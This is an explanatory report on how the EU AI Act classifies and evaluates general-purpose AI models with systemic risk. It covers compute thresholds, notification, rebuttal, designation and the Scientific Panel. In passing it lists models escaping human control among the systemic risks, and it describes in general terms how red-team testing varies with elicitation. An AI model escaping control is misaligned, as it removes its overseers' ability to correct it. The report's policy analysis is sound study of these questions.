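# Who decides how the most capable AI models are evaluated under the EU AI Act

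## The Act, its institutions and the kinds of rules it uses

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that sorts job applications, and riskier uses carry more duties. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists four levels of risk, from banned practices to uses with minimal or no risk.

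Chapter V of the Act, by contrast, covers the models that products are built on. A model is the trained network itself, before anyone builds it into a chatbot or a coding tool, and one model can be used in thousands of systems. Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of the most capable models have further duties, including evaluating the model by methods "reflecting the state of the art". Chapter V does not list these methods, so developers, the Commission, outside experts and standards bodies all have some part in deciding what they are, with very unequal powers.

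### The definitions

The European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the definitions that Chapter V uses. A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems. The definition applies however the model is distributed, whether anyone may download it or it is offered through a paid service. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for money or for free.

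The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The threshold therefore rises as those models improve, without any amendment to the law, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago may no longer meet it. The word "recorded" implies that somebody has measured the leading models, but the definition does not specify who measures them or how.

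Systemic risk is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant effect on the EU market. The effect may come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists five examples: incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, attacks on computer systems, models that escape human control, manipulation of people on a harmful scale, and threats to fundamental rights.

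The extra duties apply to models in the legal category "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (here, "model with systemic risk"). High-impact capabilities are enough to put a model in this category, so the Commission does not first have to prove that the particular model is dangerous.

### How these rules got into the Act, and when they apply

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules on general-purpose AI models. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe how its popularity surprised EU legislators. The Council, where the national governments sit, then sought to extend the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems, but only after a further Commission measure. The European Parliament wanted the statute itself to include duties for "foundation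 models".

In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that opposed both courses. They objected to untested norms for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, possibly followed by European standards. The final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission, known as the trilogue, were private and left no public record. They produced binding duties in the statute and a code of practice to supply the detail until standards exist. Neither Parliament's nor Council's position had included codes of practice, so the three governments' paper is the most likely source of the idea.

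The legislators worked fast and left much unsettled. Christoph Winter, general editor of the first scholarly commentary devoted to these provisions, says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential ones allow more than one reasonable interpretation.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply in stages. Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, except for the article on fines for model providers, according to *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial online copy of the Act. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. In the year between, providers had duties, but the Commission could not fine them for breaches.

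Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* explains that suppliers needed time to adapt them. The extension covers only those models, so a developer with a 2024 model on the market still had to comply at once for any new model it released in autumn 2025.

In 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and has been in force since 27 July 2026.

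### The institutions

The European Commission is the EU's executive and proposes its laws. National authorities police many AI systems, but the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models. The EU's law amending the Act restates this exclusive competence.

The AI Office, which does this work, is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. Under the definitions in Article 3, every reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission, so any judgement the AI Office makes on an evaluation is legally the Commission's.

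The AI Board consists of one representative from each Member State. It advises the Commission and helps the Member States apply the Act consistently.

The Scientific Panel is a group of 60 independent experts who support the AI Office and the national authorities. It can send the AI Office a qualified alert, a reasoned warning that a model may pose systemic risk, but only the Commission can make a decision based on it. According to the European Commission, the panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement started in August 2026. By then, the AI Office had also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whose work includes model testing and evaluation, as Lead Scientific Adviser.

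Parliament and the Council made the Act and can change it. They can also veto some of the Commission's actions under it. The Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on what the text means.

### The kinds of rule

Six kinds of rule bear on how developers evaluate models. The table runs roughly from the strongest to the weakest.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who can block it | Does it bind? |
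|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation, such as the Act itself | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Either of the two, by refusing to adopt it | Yes, directly and in every Member State |
| Delegated act | The Commission | Parliament or Council, by objecting in time | Yes |
| Implementing act | The Commission | A committee of Member State representatives | Yes |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | The bodies' own members, who work by consensus; the Commission, by not publishing the reference | No, but a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity |
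| Guidelines | The Commission, which has to involve the AI Board | Nobody, formally | No; they tell providers how the Commission reads the law |
| Code of practice | In 2025, independent experts whom the AI Office appointed | The Commission, by finding it inadequate | No; a provider may sign it and use it to show compliance |

A delegated act amends or supplements non-essential parts of a law. The European Commission gives the threshold for models with systemic risk as an example of what it can adapt this way. Under the Act as amended in July 2026, a delegated act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by three more. They can also withdraw the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts at any time. Otherwise, that power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of them opposes the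 renewal.

The Commission uses implementing acts to set uniform conditions for applying a law. Representatives of the national governments vote on each draft in a committee. If a qualified majority opposes the draft, the Commission cannot adopt it, but may amend it or go to an appeal committee. Parliament has no vote. Under Article 56, the Commission could have used an implementing act to set common rules for model providers if no code of practice had been ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office had found the code inadequate. Independent experts delivered the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, and the AI Office and the AI Board judged it adequate on 1 August.

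Harmonised standards and codes of practice are both voluntary and technically detailed, but only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. A company that follows a harmonised standard counts as compliant on the points the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The preamble to the European Union's amending law describes a code's legal effect as "limited". However, a provider that stays outside the code has to show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

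The same amending law changed who assesses whether a code covers the Act's obligations. Previously the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the Member States, did this together, and the Commission could also approve a code by implementing act. Now the Commission makes the assessment alone, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion, so the Member States have only an advisory role. The Commission can no longer approve a code by implementing act.

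The order of the last two rows is debatable, since the Act attaches a legal consequence to an adequate code of practice but none to guidelines. The lack of a harmonised standard matters more for evaluation. Because none exists yet for evaluating these models, most of the practical detail is in the code, near the bottom of the table.

### What a model evaluation is

A model evaluation is any test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what effects it has when people use it. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which score the model on a fixed set of tasks. In red-teaming, which the Act calls adversarial testing, people try to make the model misbehave. Other evaluations compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

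In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether its model could break into a company's computer network. Testers build a sealed imitation of such a network, plant some known weaknesses, give the model a command line and tell it to fetch a certain file. The model succeeds in 4 of 50 attempts. A second team then runs the same test on a version of the model without the training to refuse harmful requests, with better tools and ten times the computing time. This version succeeds in 30 of 50 attempts.

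Both teams tested correctly, but they differed in elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out what a model can do. The first figure reflects the product as ordinary users experience it, and the second is closer to what a determined attacker might get out of it. A law that requires "the state of the art" doesn't settle which figure counts, whether 50 attempts are enough, or what success rate should oblige the developer to add safeguards, so someone still has to decide.

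### Where evaluation enters the Act

Evaluation matters at three points in Chapter V's life, and a different actor may decide at each of them.

Evaluation first matters in deciding whether a model is covered at all, before any duty to test exists. Under the rule reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, a model falls into the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can take that decision on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. The article does not specify who carries out the evaluation. Much of the classification depends on a simpler measure, because the law presumes high-impact capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetical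 steps). The Commission has the most power at this stage. It designates models, and it can change the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks by delegated act, subject to the veto of Parliament and Council.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires the provider of a covered model to evaluate it "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The provider must also conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. At this stage, the provider makes the initial choice of tests and runs them. The commitments drafted by the independent experts narrow that choice for providers that have signed the Code, while those that have not signed must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

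Finally, the Commission can check the provider's work. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists the powers that the Commission has been able to use through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. They include requesting documents and access to a model to evaluate it, backed by corrective measures and fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* places the enforcement powers over model providers in Articles 91 to 93. When the AI Office uses that access, the regulator chooses the test instead of the company. In the invented case above, a developer might report 4 successes out of 50 in good faith, while the AI Office runs the harder version and counts 30.

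## How a model comes to be covered: training compute, rebuttal and designation

Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model only if the model is classified as having systemic risk. Under Article 51, as reproduced by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a model falls into this category if it meets a test for high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it qualifies, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII.

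### A capability test with a compute shortcut

Testing whether a model has high-impact capabilities means measuring it against the most advanced models. But the Act does not specify tools for this comparison, and a company that is still planning a model has nothing to measure. Article 51(2) avoids both problems by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), unless the provider shows otherwise.

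*Training Compute Thresholds*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, defends using training compute as a shortcut for deciding which models to cover. Compute correlates with capability and risk, a company can calculate it early in development, and outsiders can verify it. Benchmark scores are available only after there is a model to test, and they depend on how much effort testers put into drawing out its abilities. A compute threshold still misclassifies some models, because a company can use a lot of compute to train a mediocre model or train a very good one with less.

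The Act does not presume that a model below the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP lacks high-impact capabilities. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP may still have them, and on the wording of the Act its provider then has the same duties as the provider of any other model with systemic risk. In practice it is hard to see how anyone would find out. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the compute threshold as the only trigger for an original developer's duty to notify, unless a delegated act adds another. On that reading, the provider would have no duty to report the model, even though the same guidelines make it subject to Article 55 from the moment the model has high-impact capabilities. It would also have no clear test for whether the model has them.

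One report in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a test based on existing benchmarks. It applies principal components analysis, a statistical method that reduces many correlated scores to a few underlying numbers, to the benchmark scores of many models and uses the result to identify those with high-impact capabilities. The proposal would have legal force only if the Commission adopted something like it by delegated act.

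### Working out the compute

For a dense transformer, the standard design for language models, engineers commonly estimate training compute like this:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D the number of training tokens (the words and fragments of words in the training data). The factor is 6 because, for each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and the training software performs about four more to calculate how to correct the parameters.

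Take two invented models, both trained on 15 trillion tokens. One has 400 billion parameters and the other 70 billion.

- Larger model: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP
- Smaller model: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The larger model's training compute is 3.6 times the threshold, so the law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. The smaller model's is 63% of the threshold, so the law makes no such presumption.

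The annex to the European Commission's guidelines gives the same formula, with the caveat that it suits "some" dense large language models. It would overstate the figure for a mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network works on each token, if P were the total parameter count. The annex also accepts a calculation from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second and U the share of that speed they achieve. One of the annex's examples assumes Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, running at half that speed. At that rate, the larger invented model needs about 20 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for 84 days. The same 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over 23 days.

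Providers may use either method, or another, if in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. This tolerance doesn't change the outcome for the two invented models. With 30% more compute, the smaller one would reach 8.2 × 10^24, still below the 10^25 threshold, and with 30% less, the larger one would still be above it at 2.5 × 10^25. If a provider reports an estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, however, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions and the uncertainty, which it can then check.

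### What counts as training compute

The formula covers a single training process, but the Act's threshold applies to the cumulative total. The European Commission generally expects providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, the long first run on a large amount of data, as well as fine-tuning. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after pre-training begins as part of one lifecycle, so a provider cannot restart the count with each new round of fine-tuning.

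The provider also has to count the computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written, if that data is not publicly accessible. This includes samples it threw away, so a provider that generated 100 samples and trained on the best 10 has to count the computation for all 100.

This could push the smaller invented model above the threshold. Suppose that 5 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens were private text that the developer generated with its own 400-billion-parameter model. Generating text takes only two operations per parameter per token, so the extra compute is 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The total rises to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption applies.

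The provider may leave out the following:

- compute for synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- model evaluations and red-teaming, if they serve purely to diagnose the model
- failed experiments and exploratory research that improved the model only through what the staff learnt
- training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during fine-tuning
- training of a parent model from which the developer distilled this one

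Because compute spent on evaluations is excluded, thorough testing never pushes a model over the threshold. The exclusion for parent models matters more. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, and the small model can inherit much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. In the example above, the provider counts the 4 × 10^24 FLOP spent on generating text but not the 3.6 × 10^25 spent on training the model that wrote it. The law firm DLA Piper reads the guidelines as requiring developers to include the original model's compute, but the annex's list of exclusions is explicit, so that reading is hard to sustain for the systemic-risk threshold.

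Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the modifier becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the larger invented model, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the presumption of high-impact capabilities would carry over to the modified version. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach a third. DLA Piper objects that it has seen fine-tuning materially change a model's capabilities with far less compute. If that is right, a company could make a downloadable model considerably more dangerous and remain outside Article 55, because the one-third threshold, though only indicative, is the only number that anyone can check.

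### Notifying the Commission

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities or it becomes known that the model will.

Companies usually know that a model will cross the compute threshold before it does, because they reserve chips and budget months ahead and so know roughly how much compute a run will take. The European Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts, and to notify it at that stage if the estimate is above the threshold. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would have to notify the Commission before there was anything to test. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer keeps monitoring its actual and expected use of compute throughout the model's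 lifecycle.

In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose a similar point for notification, when the company commits resources to pre-training. They also want more clarity on what counts as reasonable certainty that a model will exceed the threshold. Otherwise, a company could delay notification by keeping its plans provisional on paper.

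The notification gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how the provider arrived at it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the provider submits it through EU SEND, a secure platform. The provider does not have to attach evaluation results unless it wants to contest the classification.

A provider that fails to notify risks a fine, and the Commission can designate the model anyway. If it does, the duties apply from when the model met the condition, so failing to notify does not delay them.

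### Contesting the classification

When a provider notifies the Commission of a model, it may argue that the model should not be classified as having systemic risk. Under Article 52, the provider must give "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject arguments that do not meet this standard.

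The European Commission allows a provider to argue that a model over the compute threshold lacks high-impact capabilities, because by definition only those capabilities give rise to systemic risk. The provider must produce the evidence, which should include what it knows about the model's capabilities, including benchmark results. If training is unfinished, the provider can submit forecasts, for example from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from the scores of smaller or partly trained models. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the architecture, the data and how they filtered it, the training techniques, the types of input and output, the tools the model will use and the length of text it can handle at once.

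The Commission then asks whether these arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It considers the benchmark scores and how far the model exceeds the threshold. Other things being equal, a model at 1.1 × 10^25 would have a better chance of rebutting the presumption than one at 3.6 × 10^25. A developer whose large model makes only video might also have a case, if the scores showed that the model could do little else.

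On the Commission's reading, a highly capable model poses systemic risk even if its provider has trained it to refuse dangerous requests or restricted who may use it. The provider therefore can't avoid its duties under Article 55 by arguing that it has such safeguards, though it can use them to meet those duties.

This is the first point at which the quality of an evaluation can decide a legal question. A provider contesting its classification has an incentive to get low scores, and weak elicitation produces them. The guidelines prescribe no benchmarks for this purpose and no minimum effort in testing, so a provider could run its model with poor prompts and no tools and submit accurate but low scores. The Commission's safeguards are the high burden of proof and the long list of background information, which would let its staff notice scores that look too low for a model of that size. DLA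 Piper points out that it is hard for a company to prove that unexpected abilities have not emerged and will not emerge later, and that the Commission has wide discretion over which models count as the most advanced.

The European Commission says that before it rejects a provider's arguments, it sends the provider a draft decision to respond to and gives it access to the file. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision, which the provider can challenge in the EU courts. However, Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the duties for models with systemic risk continue to apply in the meantime.

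If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, or if the information it gave turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also later designate the model based on Annex XIII.

### Designation and the Annex XIII criteria

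The Commission can designate models that the compute threshold does not cover, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the annex that lists what the Commission must take into account.

| Criterion in Annex XIII | What the Commission considers |
|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | How many the model has |
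| (b) Data | The quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens |
| (c) Compute | Operations used in training, or a combination of other measures such as estimated cost, time and energy |
| (d) Inputs and outputs | Text, images and so on; the state of the art for each; specific types such as biological sequences |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations | Including how many tasks the model performs without further training, how well it adapts to new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use |
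| (f) Impact on the internal market through reach | Presumed once the provider has made the model available to 10,000 registered business users established in the EU |
| (g) End-users | How many have registered |

The annex doesn't assign weights to the criteria or set a minimum score. Recital 111, in the preamble to the Act, calls for an "overall assessment", so the Commission could designate a small model with remarkable test results or decline to designate a large one with ordinary results. It can also amend the criteria by delegated act.

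Point (e) covers benchmarks and evaluations, and again the Act does not specify who runs them. The Commission could rely on the provider's results, on published tests by outsiders or on its own tests. If it based a designation largely on evaluations, it would have to explain in its reasons which tests it trusted and how hard the testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities. Those reasons would show what the Commission regards as a proper evaluation more clearly than any other step in classification.

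*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), written by external experts for the Joint Research Centre, argues that having many users creates risks of its own. Its examples are mostly forms of bias. If a chat assistant slants its answers on a political question, the effect on any single user may be trivial, but across millions of users it can shift public opinion. Even a model far from the frontier can have this effect. The paper proposes that providers above certain thresholds report their monthly users, and considers this compatible with the Act.

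The Act's text gives support for designating a model because of its reach, since Annex XIII mentions reach twice and Article 51 allows designation for an equivalent "impact" as well as equivalent capabilities. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so a provider with a popular but unexceptional model could argue that its biases, however widespread, are not that kind of risk. The 10,000-user presumption doesn't resolve this, because it establishes only that the model has a high impact on the market through its reach. That is one of seven criteria, and the Commission still has to make the overall assessment.

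Before designating a model, the Commission must hear the provider. Article 52 of the Act doesn't mention this, but Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives every person the right to be heard before any individual measure that would affect them adversely is taken. If the Commission designates a model on the Annex XIII criteria, the provider's duties begin when the provider learns of the decision.

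The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation, and again six months after the Commission confirms it. Article 52 requires each request to give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. One plausible new reason is that other companies have released far more capable models.

Providers whose models are covered through the compute presumption have no equivalent procedure. They can object when they notify, but Article 52 reserves later reassessment for models that the Commission designated under Annex XIII. Because high-impact capabilities are judged against the most advanced models, a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP may stop having them as newer models improve and still be presumed to have them, unless the Commission changes the threshold or finds some informal way to release it.

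### The Scientific Panel and its alerts

The Scientific Panel gives people outside the Commission a formal way to start this process. Its 60 members serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, according to the European Commission. The Commission selected them for expertise in fields such as capability evaluation, cyber offence and compute measurement. It accepted at most three nationals of any one country and, among equally qualified candidates, preferred those of the under-represented gender. Most members work in academia and the rest in public-sector, independent research or civil-society organisations. They have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

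The members include Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI. Both organisations test models for dangerous behaviour. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is also a member, as is Alessandro Abate, whom the AI Office appointed as its Lead Scientific Adviser. Abate therefore advises the Office and also sits on the body that can alert it. The Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest.

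According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue a qualified alert when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The panel doesn't have to prove its suspicion. The alert must name a contact point at the provider and set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and it may include information the panel has gathered itself.

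Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a copy of the implementing act that governs the panel, sets a stricter rule for the vote, requiring a simple majority of the members. With all 60 seats filled, that means 31 votes in favour, so abstaining or missing the vote has the same effect as voting against the alert. A few specialists who have seen something worrying in a model's results therefore have to convince many colleagues from other fields.

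An alert obliges the Commission to do very little. After informing the AI Board, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter, for instance by requesting documents or access to the model. Under Article 52, it may also designate a model following an alert about a concrete risk. The article doesn't mention alerts on the other ground, but the omission matters little because the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. The panel's main leverage is reputational, since the Commission would face pressure to explain itself if it ignored a reasoned warning from 31 experts and the warning proved right.

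### What has become public

No rebuttal (successful or failed), qualified alert or designation appears to have become public by early November 2026. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, lists a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control over models, model monitoring and recursive self-improvement (AI systems that help to build better ones), but mentions no alert. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* confirms that the AI Office has received information from providers since August 2025 and held technical discussions with them, but names no models.

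These procedures may have been used without the public knowing. Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to publish notifications or its answers to rebuttals, and Article 90 doesn't require the scientific panel to publish its alerts. A provider may, for example, have contested its classification in confidence and won.

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. No such list seems to be public. Without it, outsiders can estimate a model's compute from what the developer discloses, but they cannot check whether the Commission agrees, or whether a provider that says nothing about its evaluations is required to do any.

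### A hard case: ESM3

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) tests these rules on ESM3, a model from the company EvolutionaryScale that designs proteins rather than writing text. A user supplies part of a protein's amino acid sequence, its three-dimensional shape or its biological function, and the model fills in the rest. It comes in versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, while the larger two are available only through an online service with safety filters.

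They fear that such a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. To assess this, they divide an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. They ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that these are subjective judgements based on the model's documentation. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. Their argument gives EvolutionaryScale a reason to assess the danger, which is roughly what Article 55 would require, but it doesn't show how large the danger is.

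ESM3 falls below the compute threshold for the presumption, so it would be covered only if the Commission designated it. Several points favour designation. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output. Recital 110 includes lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks. Published research describes ESM3 as a frontier model in its field, and point (d) of the annex refers to the state of the art for each modality, so the Commission wouldn't have to show that ESM3 matches chatbots at the tasks they perform.

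All of this assumes that ESM3 is a general-purpose AI model. Only general-purpose models can be classified as having systemic risk, so a specialised model is excluded however dangerous it may be. ESM3 may not meet the requirement of "significant generality". It can predict shapes, generate new sequences and annotate functions, but all these tasks concern proteins, and the Act doesn't specify whether generality within a single field is enough.

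The preamble offers support both for and against treating ESM3 as a general-purpose model. Under Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. Even the smallest version of ESM3 meets the size threshold. However, Recital 99's typical example is large generative models that produce text, audio, images or video, which suggests that the legislators had much broader abilities in mind than ESM3's.

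The European Commission's guidelines strongly suggest that a protein model is not a general-purpose model. Under their indicative criterion, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose language because it lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in the Commission's view no other modality gives a model such a wide range of abilities. A protein model also looks much less like a chatbot than like the guidelines' examples of models outside the definition, which include those trained specifically to play chess or to model weather patterns or physical systems.

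The downloadable version probably fails on compute as well. Qureshi and colleagues give it 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens, which implies about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP (6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11)). Reaching the 10^23 mark would have taken more than 15 passes through the data. They put its training at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but that figure most likely belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters. If so, the downloadable version, which worries them most because anyone can run it without filters, meets neither part of the criterion.

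But the criterion is only indicative. A model that fails it still counts as general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it displays significant generality and performs a wide range of tasks. The dispute is then about how to measure generality, and existing research wouldn't help ESM3's critics much. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes scoring models in four cognitive domains, including comprehension and expression, and quantitative and logical reasoning. A model that outputs only proteins would be hard to score in most of them.

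Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. As the quickest remedy, they suggest that the Commission interpret "generality" more broadly and designate the model, preferably while revising its guidelines to match. The Commission could do both without asking Parliament or the Council. Qureshi and colleagues also discuss amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model even if it wasn't general-purpose, which would remove the doubt but take much longer.

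Designating EvolutionaryScale's model would be vulnerable in court unless the Commission revised its guidelines first, or at least at the same time. The company could cite the existing guidelines, and EU case law requires the Commission to justify any departure from rules of practice it has published for itself. The revision would need careful drafting, because a definition broad enough to cover every capable scientific model would also cover many that nobody considers a threat. Even then, the practical effect on the smallest version would be limited. EvolutionaryScale released it in 2024, so the extension for older models would give the company until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

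## Changing the thresholds and adding benchmarks by delegated act

If the 10^25 FLOP threshold turns out to cover the wrong models, the Commission can change it without proposing a new law. Article 51(3) lets it amend the threshold and add benchmarks by delegated act, and Article 52(4) lets it amend the designation criteria in Annex XIII the same way.

### What the two powers cover

Under Article 51(3), as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2 and to "supplement benchmarks and indicators", but only "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art".

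"Shall" normally creates a duty, but here the duty arises only when a change is necessary. The Commission judges that itself, and the Act sets no deadline. By contrast, the EU's law on biocides required the Commission to adopt criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals by December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court ruled in 2015 that the Commission had broken the law. A government trying to force a new compute threshold would have a harder time, because it would first have to prove that the old one no longer reflected the state of the art.

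The reference to thresholds in "paragraphs 1 and 2" is odd, since paragraph 1 contains no number. It sets out only the two routes into the category, high-impact capabilities and a Commission decision. The reference is probably a drafting slip, or it anticipates cut-off scores that the Commission might later attach to benchmarks under paragraph 1. It could also be read more broadly, as letting the Commission rewrite the two routes and so redefine which models the law covers, but that reading would conflict with the Treaty, as explained below.

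The phrase "supplement benchmarks" is also puzzling, because the article lists no benchmarks to supplement. It may mean adding benchmarks to the compute threshold, which, according to Recital 111 on the European Commission's website, "should be supplemented with benchmarks and indicators for model capability".

The Act also does not settle whether the threshold should go up or down. It gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since developers can reach the same capability with less compute, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, since more developers can afford 10^25 FLOP.

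The Commission can amend Annex XIII by "specifying and updating" its criteria. It could, for instance, change the presumption about 10,000 business users, or list the benchmarks that count under point (e) and prescribe how testers must run them. No model would enter the category automatically, because the Commission would still have to designate each one. A benchmark added under Article 51(3) could work more like the compute threshold, with providers checking their own models against it.

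The Commission's powers to change the thresholds and add benchmarks do not extend to the tests that Article 55 requires. A benchmark adopted for classification would determine whether a provider has to evaluate its model for systemic risk, but not how. Still, if the Commission made a testing protocol binding for classification, that protocol would be an obvious point of reference for the evaluations under Article 55.

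### From draft to binding rule

Article 97 sets the procedure for both powers:

1. The Commission consults experts from each Member State. It also normally publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
2. It adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Parliament or the Council can object within three months, or six if either extends the period. An objection takes a majority of all members in Parliament (361 of 720) or a qualified majority of governments in the Council.
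4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so early if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

The national experts only advise on a delegated act, whereas the committee for an implementing act can block it. Under recital 111, the AI Office should engage with scientists, industry and civil society, but none of them has a veto. Parliament and the Council can reject the delegated act but can't amend it, so they could not change a proposed threshold of 10^26 to 5 × 10^25.

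If Parliament or the Council revokes the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts, those already in force still apply. If Parliament later wanted to undo a threshold it had not objected to, it would need a new delegated act from the Commission or new legislation.

### What a benchmark would have to predict

Under recital 111, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. They may also take into account how the provider will market the model and how many users it may affect. Recitals aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles, so a benchmark that was a weak predictor would be easier to challenge.

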